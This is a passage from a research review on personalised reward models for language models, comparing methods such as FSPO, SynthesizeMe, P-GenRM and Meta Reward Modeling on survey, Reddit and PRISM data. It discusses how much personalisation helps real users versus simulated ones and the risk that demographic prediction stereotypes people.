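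### Tests on people from outside the training population

Testing on a random split of one pool of people can't show whether a prior is wrong for other populations. In Cai and colleagues' ablation experiment, the full method scored 64.8% for seen users and 64.9% for unseen ones, as expected when both groups come from the same pool.

Adapting to new users can be harder even when they only combine familiar tastes in new ways. Singh and colleagues tested FSPO on writing reviews for simulated users who differed in how positive and how concise they wanted a review to be. Given eight of a user's past choices, FSPO beat the original model 80.4% of the time for users in the training data and 73.6% of the time for new users whose tastes lay between those of the training users.

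The researchers also tested FSPO, which had been trained on invented people, with 50 real people recruited evenly across continents. Each person made nine choices and then compared answers to 11 new questions. Participants preferred FSPO's answers to the original model's 68% of the time, and to those of a model trained on example answers from the same data 72% of the time. This is encouraging evidence that FSPO transfers from invented people to real ones, but it doesn't show how much of the preference was due to personalisation. With invented people, training without any personal information produced a 72% win rate over the original model. A better test would compare FSPO's answers with those it gives when shown a different person's choices. The questions covered everyday matters such as travel and recipes, and avoided contested values.

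Zhao and colleagues came closer to testing a shift between communities by leaving whole countries out of training. They used 14 countries' answers to 2,554 survey questions, trained on 40%, 60% or 80% of the countries, and adapted to the rest from 15 or 20 examples. The similarity between the predicted and real distributions of answers was 8.4% higher than with the next-best method. In a similar test on 22 American demographic groups, the advantage was 7.1%, and training on more groups improved the results.

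The countries are a stronger test than the American groups because the American groups overlap. For example, a college graduate can also belong to a religious group in the data. But all groups answered the same questions, so training may have included other countries' answers to the questions in the test. The task was also to predict a country's average answers, which vary less than individual tastes. In a separate test on individuals from American surveys, the method again did best, but those people came from the same surveys as the training group. The main country results are also averaged across countries, which can hide a country for which the prior is badly wrong.

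## Predicting judgments from what a person has said

People express their values in words as well as choices, for example by filling in surveys, commenting on other people's behaviour or telling chatbots what they want. A developer can prompt a language model with these statements, a written summary of them, or facts such as the person's age and country, and ask it to predict the person's next judgment. This requires no weights or latent vector specific to that person. The model's prior over people comes largely from pretraining, where it learned which views tend to go together.

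### Survey answers as evidence

Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of prediction in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* They used the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about subjects such as religion, politics and ethics. They rewrote the answers to 253 questions as statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". Their dataset, IndieValueCatalog, has about 242 statements from each of 93,000 people. For each of 800 test people, a language model read up to 200 of the person's statements and then predicted the person's answers to 39 other questions.

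The table shows the share of answers predicted correctly. The coarse version of the test merges answers that lean the same way, and the detailed version keeps them separate.

| Method | Coarse | Detailed |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 45.4% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o, no information about the person | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o, demographics | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o, 200 statements | 63.5% | 35.6% |
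| Most common answer worldwide | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| Majority of the most similar respondents | 73.7% | 59.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B trained on the survey | 74.7% | 60.6% |

With 50 statements, GPT-4o scored 60.6% on the coarse version, about the same as it did with demographics. The best method that used no language model found the respondents who shared the most answers with the test person and predicted the majority answer among them.

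This simple method beat GPT-4o because it could look up how other people had answered the test question, and GPT-4o could not. Even the most common answer worldwide, which ignores the individual, beat GPT-4o with 200 of the person's statements. Information about the person helped both methods by about the same amount. It raised GPT-4o's score by 8.7 points, and using similar respondents' answers instead of the worldwide majority added 8.8 points. Nearly all of the ten-point difference between the two methods therefore comes from knowing how people in general answer these questions.

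The trained Llama model had this advantage too, since its training data included other people's answers to all 253 questions, but it needed far fewer of them, at most 1,600 per question. When the researchers limited the copying method to 1,600 respondents, its accuracy fell to 70.4%. Copying also can't work for a question nobody has answered. A reward model faces that situation whenever a chatbot writes something new, so it has to interpret the new case as well as use information about the person.

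We can't tell how close 74.7% is to the best possible score, because people don't always give the same answer twice and the World Values Survey normally questions each respondent only once. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes work on another survey in which predictions are compared with how consistently people answered over two weeks.

The statements helped much more on some topics than on others, raising GPT-4o's accuracy from 37% to 73% on religious questions but leaving it at 58% on economic ones. This may be partly because the 200 statements included answers to other questions on the same topic, and a person's answer to one question about religion helps a lot in predicting their answers to others.

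*ExpertIVS* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) removed this help by hiding every answer on the topic being tested, which makes the task closer to Jo's transfer between survey topics. The study used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, and 480 respondents from 12 countries. Given statements in the style of IndieValueCatalog, the model predicted 52.1% of answers. This rose to 57.4% when language models prompted to act as sociologists first wrote up each section of the person's survey. The improvement was 13.7 points in Britain but 0.1 in Egypt. The study's scoring accepts any answer in the right range, so these figures are not comparable with those in the table.

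The models in the original study date from 2024 or earlier, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 64.7% on the coarse version. Newer models may do better, but they won't automatically have information on how common each answer is, and lacking it was GPT-4o's main disadvantage here.

### How much a written profile keeps

A person can't easily check what a model will conclude from a list of 200 statements. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra et al., 2025), one language model read some of a person's ratings and wrote a short description of the values behind them, called a value profile. A second model, the decoder, then predicted the person's other ratings from this profile alone.

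They measured how much each kind of information helps by how far it lowers the prediction loss. If $y$ is the rating that person $r$ gave to item $x$, and $g(r)$ is the information about the person, the usable information is

$$I(g)=\mathbb E\big[-\ln p_{\varnothing}(y\mid x)\big]-\mathbb E\big[-\ln p_g(y\mid x,g(r))\big]$$

Here $p_{\varnothing}$ comes from a decoder trained without any information about the person, and $p_g$ from one trained with $g(r)$. The test uses people who appear in neither decoder's training data. Suppose the first decoder always gives the person's actual rating a probability of 50%, a decoder given past ratings gives it 65%, and one given a profile gives it 61%. The usable information is then 0.26 for the ratings and 0.20 for the profile, so the profile keeps about 76% of the ratings' usable information. A fact that the decoder ignores adds nothing to this measure,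 even if a better decoder could use it.

Profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70% of the usable information in the ratings on the four largest datasets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, offensive chatbot conversations and moral judgments. The percentage is a share of how much past ratings improve predictions, not of how much people differ. Profiles from smaller Gemma models gave no significant benefit on the chatbot conversations.

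Demographics substantially improved predictions only on the political opinions, where party affiliation was highly predictive. On the other datasets with demographic data, the gain was small and usually not statistically significant. Combining profiles and demographics generally gave the best predictions, so each contains information the other lacks.

Sorensen and colleagues also grouped people by choosing a few profiles and assigning each person to the one that best predicted their ratings. Two groups kept 51% of the usable information for political opinions and 60% for chatbot conversations, and eight groups did about as well as individual profiles on both tasks. People's disagreements on those tasks may therefore follow a few common patterns. Grouping kept much less information for hate speech and moral judgments.

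A profile can predict a person's answers better than the full record it summarises. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, gave two small models, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini, information about 100 Americans who had answered hundreds of survey questions. A profile divided into background, way of making decisions, and values predicted new answers 1.2 to 1.3 points better than the raw survey. Adding the values section to the other two raised accuracy by 1.4 points for nano and 1.2 for mini. Almost all of that increase came from questions about what people would pay for products. The gains are small and depend on how heavily the pricing questions are weighted. When every task counts equally, only mini's overall gain over the raw survey remains significant.

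Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, get the profile from a psychological questionnaire. Its 57 items measure how much a person prioritises each of 19 values, such as security or achievement, relative to their own average. Not every value matters to every question, so the method multiplies the person's score for a value, $u_v$, by its relevance to the question, $r_v$:

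$$s_v=u_v\,r_v,\qquad r_v\in\{0,\,0.5,\,1\}$$

Suppose someone asks whether to take a job abroad, and their scores are 0.8 for security, 0.5 for achievement and −0.3 for caring for others. If the relevance scores are 0.5, 1 and 1, multiplying each pair gives 0.4, 0.5 and −0.3. The method then instructs the language model to emphasise achievement and security, and to give less weight to caring for others.

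The researchers then had another language model rate which values each answer expressed, and correlated the ratings with the person's priorities. The average correlation was 0.131 with no information about the person and 0.133 with demographics. It rose to 0.292 with the full profile and 0.372 with only the selected values. Adding fine-tuning for each value raised it to 0.522 but made the reasoning somewhat worse. The correlations measure how closely an answer reflects someone's stated priorities. Poole and Jahanbakhsh don't aim to predict people's choices, and a person might prefer an answer that challenges their priorities.

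### Past comments and moral verdicts

Comments on real situations are closer than questionnaires to the judgments a reward model needs. On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a conflict and ask others whether they behaved acceptably. Lee and Goldwasser (2025), in *Towards Characterizing Subjectivity of Individuals through Modeling Value Conflicts and Trade-offs*, collected about 18,700 verdicts by eight of the forum's most active commenters. Their method, SOLAR, identifies the values that conflict in a new situation, such as personal freedom and a partner's emotional needs. It then finds the commenter's five most relevant past trade-offs and gives them to GPT-4o, which predicts the verdict.

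The table shows F1 scores out of 100. A situation counts as controversial if fewer than 70% of commenters agreed on the verdict.

| Information given to GPT-4o | All situations | Controversial |
|---|---|---|
| Other people's comments, chosen at random | 72.2 | 52.7 |
| The person's own comments, chosen at random | 75.0 | 55.4 |
| The person's comments on similar situations | 76.8 | 55.7 |
| The person's past value trade-offs (SOLAR) | 78.1 | 60.6 |

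Predictions based on other people's comments scored 72.2, so most of the apparent success comes from verdicts that nearly everyone shares. On controversial situations, the same method scored little better than guessing. SOLAR beat it by 6 points across all situations and by 8 on the controversial ones, and the 8-point gap is the better measure of what SOLAR learned about the individual. Fine-tuning a small language model separately for each person scored 60.0 on controversial situations, almost as high as SOLAR.

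Each of the eight people had left at least 1,782 usable verdicts, far more than most chatbot users would provide. People who comment that often may also judge more consistently than others.

### Personas for reward models

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* builds a written profile, or persona, from a person's preference pairs. The reason for a choice is rarely clear from that choice alone, so SynthesizeMe has a language model guess which answer the person chose and explain why. It discards the explanations that led to wrong guesses and keeps the set that best predicts some of the person's other choices. It then writes the persona from these explanations and selects a few past choices to include as examples.

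The examples were more useful than the personas. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and data from Chatbot Arena, accuracy was 56.7% with no personal information, 53.7% with the persona alone, and 62.0% with examples, whether or not the persona was included. On PRISM, accuracy was 53.9% with demographics and 54.4% without them.

The reward model in *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) writes a new persona of the user for each prompt, because the same person may want a brief answer while driving and an expressive one in casual conversation. It turns the persona into weighted criteria and scores the answers against them. The researchers first trained the model on example evaluations, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for ranking answers correctly and for writing criteria that matched what the user had said they wanted.

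They compared methods using an eight-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted model, no personal information | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| Prompted model, past choices | 58.5% | 56.2% |
| Prompted model, SynthesizeMe | 61.1% | 54.7% |
| Pooled reward model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| Pooled reward model with SynthesizeMe | 69.8% | 62.8% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |
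| P-GenRM with extra evaluations | 75.9% | 68.1% |

As in the survey, learning what people generally prefer improved predictions more than giving an untrained judge information about the individual. The benchmark exaggerates this difference because its designers kept mainly the pairs on which five prompted language models disagreed. Adding SynthesizeMe to the pooled model improved predictions on one dataset and made them slightly worse on the other. In its developers' tests, the differences were also within the margin of error.

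P-GenRM beat the pooled model by 5.5 and 2.0 points. Some of this gain may come from reasoning before scoring, which can help even without personal information. But when P-GenRM scored answers using only the preferences of eight similar users, its accuracy fell to 66.9% and 57.7%, below the pooled model's, which is better evidence that the personal information mattered.

Similar users helped as a supplement to the person's own history. The last row of the table combines 16 evaluations based on that history with eight based on similar users. Using 16 similar users instead of eight lowered accuracy to 72.6% and 64.6%.

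It's unclear how much these scores matter in use. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ranked reward models on the same two datasets, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, and compared the rankings with how well the models worked in best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. For best-of-n selection, the rank correlation was only 0.09 on both datasets. For reinforcement learning, it was 0.03 on Chatbot Arena and 0.14 on PRISM. The paper's own benchmark had higher correlations, but they were still only 0.26 and 0.37.

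### Opinions in a person's own words

The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, uses a personalised reward model to help groups find common ground. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) asked small groups in Britain about issues such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each participant privately wrote an opinion, averaging 65 words. A language model used these opinions to write many candidate group statements. The reward model then used each participant's opinion to predict how that person would rank the statements.

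The system treats these predicted rankings as votes in a simulated election. It uses a voting rule under which near-identical candidates don't split the vote, and returns the winning statement. Participants then critique it, and the system repeats the process with their critiques.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of trained human mediators 56% of the time. They also ranked revised statements higher when the system had seen their critiques than when it had not, so the critiques gave it useful information. Both results depend on the model that writes the statements as well as on the reward model, so they are only indirect evidence that the predicted rankings were accurate. An election can also pick the right winner despite errors in predicting individuals' rankings, if those errors cancel out.

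A short opinion may leave out what a person would think after more reflection. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, a language model leads people through a conversation in which they criticise examples of behaviour and work out what they want. A second model uses the conversation to score new behaviour for that person. With 30 participants, this method was 9% to 12% more accurate than a version without reflection. Reflection also partly addresses the worry of Ghafouri and colleagues that people form preferences on the spot, though the conversation could influence what they decide.

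### Does this stereotype people?

Jiang and colleagues object that predicting values from demographics reduces people to stereotypes. Like a pooled reward model, a model that predicts a group's majority view for every member is wrong about every dissenter and makes the group look unanimous.

Current models behave similarly. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) used six of them, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, to predict the life satisfaction of 93,901 World Values Survey respondents from their profiles. The predictions varied much less than the respondents' real answers but largely preserved the differences between socioeconomic groups.

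Demographics are also weak evidence about individuals. When Jiang and colleagues trained Llama on demographics alone, it scored 67.4%, only 2.5 points above the worldwide majority. Trained on the same number of examples with statements, it scored 73.5%, or 8.5 points above. In the survey test, demographics helped GPT-4o about as much as 50 statements did, but some of that help may have come from learning the person's country, and so which answers were common there. Training removes most of this effect, because the model learns how people usually answer.

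Demographics are most useful when a person has said nothing about the topic in question, which is also when developers will be most tempted to use them. In *ExpertIVS*, removing demographics hardly changed accuracy when the profile covered every topic, but lowered it from 57.4% to 54.8% when the researchers hid the topic being tested. Ye and colleagues found no significant gain from letting the model that wrote the profiles draw inferences from demographics instead of keeping to what people had said.

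Using a person's own statements only partly answers the objection, because the copying method also groups people, in this case by similar answers, and assumes they share other views. This is a better guess than one based on age or country, and a person can change it by saying something new. But it can still be wrong about someone who combines views that rarely go together.

Predictions are also more accurate for some populations than for others. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B was most accurate for people in Oceania and least accurate for those in South America. Training on the worldwide survey raised its accuracy by 12.5 points in Oceania and 18.2 points in South America. A version trained only on respondents from Oceania, all of whom came from New Zealand, did poorly on most other continents. Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that their method worked least well for people who prioritised power,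 status or achievement, perhaps because language models tend to give caring and cautious answers by default.

A written profile lets people see and correct what a system has inferred about them, but this is useful only if the profile describes the individual. SynthesizeMe tested this by asking GPT-4o-mini whether personas matched what PRISM users had said they wanted from a chatbot. GPT-4o-mini rated the match as strong for 56% of users when given their own persona, but also for nearly half when given someone else's.

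## How much personalisation helps on simulated and real users

Personalised reward models beat pooled ones by 10 to 20 points on some simulated users, but by only about one point on real people. Simulations show how well a method can work when users differ sharply and choose consistently. Real people may differ less and choose less consistently, and each of them supplies few judgments.

### Who the users are

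The table compares pooled and personalised models on six groups of users. The first row shows results from the simulation by Barreto and colleagues after 30 judgments from each new user. The other rows use Meta Reward Modeling, which learns starting weights that adapt quickly to a new person. Wang and colleagues tested it on simulated users, and its developers, Cai and colleagues, tested it on real users.

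| Users | What decides their choices | Pooled | Personalised | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 simulated | Likes and dislikes for 13 features | 62.6% | 76.6% | 14.0 |
| Two simulated | Helpfulness or honesty | 49.9% | 69.6% | 19.7 |
| Four simulated | One of four qualities | 58.4% | 59.4% | 1.0 |
| 120 simulated (PersonalLLM) | Combinations of public reward models | 48.8% | 58.2% | 9.4 |
| Reddit annotators | Their own view of a summary | 67.8% | 69.0% | 1.2 |
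| PRISM participants | Their own view of a chatbot's answer | 64.2% | 64.9% | 0.7 |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because Wang and colleagues used a much smaller language model than Cai and colleagues did. But the pooled column shows how much pooled scores depend on the choice of users and pairs. With two simulated users, the researchers kept only pairs on which the users disagree, so no pooled model could beat 50%. PersonalLLM's pooled score is also near chance here, although a pooled model reached 90.5% in Lee and colleagues' test with other simulated users from the same benchmark.

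Suppose two equally large groups never make errors and disagree on a share $d$ of pairs. A perfect pooled model scores $1-d/2$ and a perfect personalised one scores 1, so personalisation can add at most $d/2$. That is 50 percentage points if the groups disagree on every pair and 5 if they disagree on a tenth.

The Reddit data comes from 40 annotators who each labelled about 3,750 pairs of summaries. They all had the same job, deciding which summary was better, and this leaves less room for personal taste than a conversation about religion does.

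PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, and the study steered many conversations towards values and controversial subjects. According to *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), each participant rated answers from up to four language models in the opening turn. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, and in each later turn the participant rated two answers from that model. Conversations averaged 3.4 turns, so about 70% of the rated turns compared two samples from one model. The models were also told to keep their answers under 50 words. People probably had less to disagree about than they would with long answers from different models.

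### Six personalised methods on the same people

Cai and colleagues repeated their comparison with 20 random splits of each dataset into seen and unseen users. On Reddit, each user in the training half supplied 100 judgments, and each unseen user supplied 50 for adaptation. The table gives accuracy for unseen users, with the standard deviation across splits.

| Method | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
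|---|---|---|
| Pretrained reward model | 59.5 ± 0.4 | 62.6 ± 0.8 |
| Pooled Bradley-Terry model | 64.2 ± 0.6 | 67.8 ± 0.8 |
| PAL | 61.4 ± 0.8 | 65.9 ± 1.1 |
| LoRe | 63.1 ± 0.8 | 68.6 ± 1.2 |
| Variational preference learning | 64.0 ± 1.2 | 67.7 ± 1.0 |
| Group Preference Optimization | 64.2 ± 1.0 | 68.0 ± 1.2 |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | 64.5 ± 1.1 | 68.0 ± 1.3 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9 ± 0.4 | 69.0 ± 0.8 |
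| Meta Reward Modeling, newer base | 65.2 ± 0.5 | 69.6 ± 0.8 |

Training on these two datasets' own judgments without distinguishing who made them (the pooled model) raised accuracy by about five points on each. Personalisation added far less. On PRISM, four of the five methods compared with Meta Reward Modeling did no better than the pooled model, and the fifth, SynthesizeMe, beat it by 0.3 points, which is well within the spread.

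The best result, 65.2%, is one point above the pooled model, but the comparison is unequal because the best result uses representations from a newer pretrained reward model. Before any further training, that newer model was already 0.6 points better than the older one on PRISM and 1.9 points better on Reddit. With the older representations, the gain is 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.2 on Reddit.

### The worst-served users

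A model can do well on average and still work badly for some people. Meta Reward Modeling's accuracy was 37.9%, well below chance, for the tenth of PRISM's unseen users it predicted worst.

Luck alone could produce this figure, because each person's three test conversations contain only about ten rated turns. Suppose each turn supplied one test pair and the model had the same 65% chance of being right on every pair for every person. Average accuracy would then be 37% for the worst tenth of people, 44% for the worst fifth and 53% for the worst half, close to the 37.9%, 43.9% and 53.2% that Cai and colleagues report.

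The match depends on the estimate of ten test pairs per person, and luck would matter less with more pairs. The model may still serve some people worse than others, but these figures aren't evidence that it does. The Reddit data are better for checking this because each annotator had almost 1,900 test pairs. Cai and colleagues mention below-chance scores only for PRISM. There, researchers could use half of each person's test judgments to identify the people the model serves worst, then score the model on the other half of those people's judgments.

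### Too few judgments, or inconsistent ones?

A shortage of judgments can't fully explain why personalisation helps real users less than simulated ones. Barreto and colleagues' simulated users gained 14 points from 30 judgments each, while unseen annotators in the Reddit data gained 1.2 from 50. For annotators in the training half, the gain over the pooled model stayed at 0.9 points when the number of judgments rose from 100 to 150. The shortage is more serious on PRISM, where a new person supplies about three conversations for adaptation. Every method Cai and colleagues tested for adapting to new people improved as those people supplied more examples.

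Inconsistent choices also shrink the gain. If a person follows a settled preference with probability $p$, a model that has the preference right matches their choice with probability $p$, and one that has it wrong matches with probability $1-p$. Any gain in getting preferences right is therefore multiplied by $2p-1$ when measured against the person's choices. The repeat judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* are consistent with $p=0.8$ on every pair, which would reduce a 20-point gain to 12 points. They are also consistent with a mix of pairs where people always follow their preference and pairs where they choose at random, which would reduce it to about 7 points. In either case, the remaining gain would be well above one point.

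PRISM's participants may be less consistent than that, but no published study seems to have asked them to judge the original pairs twice. The nearest substitute comes from Kirk and colleagues, who invited 530 of the participants back and had them both rate and rank four conversations. The top-rated conversation was also the top-ranked one 68.8% of the time. The average rank correlation was 0.57, which means that about 78% of pairs were in the same order in the ratings and the rankings, ignoring ties.

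These figures don't measure PRISM's noise ceiling. People made the two judgments within minutes of each other, so they could remember the first when they made the second. The judgments also concerned whole conversations with different models. Singh and colleagues' result of 82.8% on PRISM would put the ceiling at least that high, but only if their test pairs were comparable with Cai and colleagues'.

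### Tastes that people share

If most people want the same things, a pooled model already captures most of what can be predicted. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) offers some evidence that they do. It sorts the reasons for preferring one answer into 21 categories. When 50 people judged which reason lay behind a choice, they picked "other" only 8% of the time. But two people can share a list of reasons and still weigh them differently, for example if one cares more about detail and the other about brevity.

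Another test keeps only the cases where tastes should matter. The PRISM benchmark in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* keeps 723 people and drops prompts that a language model rated as having little potential for personalisation. Even there, P-GenRM beat a pooled model by only 2.0 points, or 4.8 with extra evaluations. But the benchmark also selects pairs by disagreement among language models, which is a poor stand-in for disagreement among people.

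A pooled model may also personalise without anyone intending it to. Kirk and colleagues point out that people with different preferences ask different things. If people who ask about scripture tend to want reverent answers, a pooled model can learn to favour such answers from the prompt alone. Simulated users usually all judge the same prompts, which removes this advantage.

To measure how far tastes are shared, researchers need several people to judge the same pairs of answers twice. Let $z$ be the probability that a given person picks the first answer. If repeated choices are independent, the rate at which people agree with themselves exceeds the rate at which they agree with one another by $2\,\mathrm{Var}(z)$. This difference is zero if everyone has the same preferences, even if each person's choices are inconsistent. Researchers can't calculate it from PRISM because each participant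 wrote their own prompts.

### Do the methods use what they learn about a person?

The methods are part of the problem. In Wang and colleagues' label swap test, reward models given a person's past choices in the prompt made little use of which answers the person had chosen.

*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) ran a similar check on recommendation data from Amazon, Yelp and Google. A language model wrote 64 explanations of why a product or place would suit a user, and a selector had to pick the one closest to the user's own review-style text. The paper measured closeness with ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on how many words two texts share in the same order. Six personalised methods learned from up to eight of each user's past interactions, while the paper's own small ranking model used only a written profile of the user.

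| Method | Amazon | Yelp | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking model with profile only | 0.264 | 0.191 | 0.169 |
| Group Preference Optimization | 0.269 | 0.196 | 0.174 |
| Variational preference learning | 0.263 | 0.192 | 0.170 |
| PAL | 0.260 | 0.190 | 0.161 |
| PReF | 0.260 | 0.179 | 0.153 |
| LoRe | 0.250 | 0.180 | 0.154 |
| SynthesizeMe | 0.196 | 0.169 | 0.138 |

The researchers then gave each user somebody else's fitted weights or past choices. No trained method's score changed by more than 0.0008, so whatever the methods had learned about individuals had almost no effect on the result.

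Ma and colleagues' explanation is that the language model already had the user's profile when it wrote the candidates, which left little for the selector to personalise. Matching the wording of a review is also a different task from predicting a choice. But swapping weights between users is an easy test for any method with personal weights, and it would show how much of the one-point gain on PRISM depends on using the right person's.

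The explanations can also combine. Suppose two equal groups disagree on 10% of pairs, so personalisation can gain at most 5 points. If people follow their own preference 80% of the time, that falls to 3 points. If a method captures 40% of those, roughly the share Meta Reward Modeling captured with two simulated users, the gain is 1.2 points. The 10% is an assumption, but the example shows that gains can be as small as those on PRISM without any single cause being extreme.

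### When the criteria are known

*Personalized RewardBench* suggests how much knowing a person's criteria could help. It uses 2,830 questions from different users, and each question comes with a list of what the user wanted from an answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to meet the criteria and another to avoid them. Without information about the user, the best model picked the right answer at most 75.94% of the time in any of three subject areas. Given the criteria, Gemini 3 Flash picked the right answer 97.8% to 99.1% of the time.

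The gap of more than 20 points does not show how much personalisation would help in practice. No user chose between the answers, and the model that scored almost perfectly had also written them to fit or miss the same criteria. Real alternatives rarely differ so neatly. Simple classifiers that used only features of style, such as sentence length or the frequency of common words, reached up to 65%, so the pairs also differed in ways other than the criteria.

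The benchmark also does not show that a reward model could work out the criteria from past judgments. Each user contributed only one question, and the main test left out the user's history. Adding that history to the prompt lowered the accuracy of standard reward models. Among models trained for the task, the results depended on the underlying language model. With three billion parameters, a pooled model without the history beat every personalised method in all three areas. With eight billion, the pooled model did much worse, and some personalised methods beat it.

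Reward models also often choose the wrong answer when the prompt states the preference outright. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) had language models write four answers to each of 1,097 tasks, varying qualities such as formality and technicality. For each answer, they then wrote a prompt that only that answer would suit. For example, one prompt is for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another is for an explanation suited to teenagers at a community safety workshop. The best of 24 reward models chose the intended answer 49.27% of the time, against 25% for guessing. In two-way comparisons, the best accuracy was 69.97%.

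As in *Personalized RewardBench*, the right answers come from how the tasks were built rather than from users' choices, although people checked a fifth of the tasks. Still, the models did not have to infer anything about the person, so their errors suggest that many reward models would fail to use even a correct description of someone's tastes.

### Real people judging personalised answers

Two years after the original PRISM study, Kirk and colleagues tested personalisation on the people it was meant for, 530 returning participants. They talked with four versions of a Llama model without knowing which was which. The table shows how often they preferred each version's opening answer and how they rated the full conversation on a 100-point scale.

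| Version | Preferred opening answer | Rating compared with standard |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on PRISM, with a learned code for each person | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on PRISM, pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Standard | 22.0% | 0 |
| Description of the person in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Pooled training accounted for three quarters of the improvement in ratings. Personalisation added the remaining 1.5 points, a statistically significant gain, but the two trained versions did not differ significantly in how often people ranked them first after a full conversation. Both trained versions wrote longer answers, which people tended to prefer. After the researchers adjusted for length, the personalised version kept an advantage over the standard model on every measure, while the pooled version lost more of its advantage. The personal codes may therefore have had a small but real effect.

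These were language models trained on preferences, not separate reward models, and every participant had supplied training data. The participants' judgments were two years old, though 92% said their original description of what they wanted still applied.

The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. Averaged over all participants, the simulated rankings correlated at 0.98 or higher with the real ones. But GPT-4o identified a person's favourite only 40.1% of the time after reading that person's conversations, and 32.3% of the time after holding its own. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. When it read the real conversations, GPT-4o also ranked the pooled model above the personalised one, the opposite of the real participants' ranking.

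Automatic judges can also overrate personalisation. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people compared answers written with and without access to their own memories, on questions where the memories made a substantial difference. When the model had ordinary instructions, people preferred the answer with memories 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9%. When the instructions encouraged it to use memories wherever possible, those figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

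When people clearly preferred one answer in a pair, they chose the answer with memories 45.0% of the time. A leading open reward model that could read the memories chose it 81.1% of the time. Reinforcement learning with that reward model would push a chatbot to bring up personal details more often than people want.
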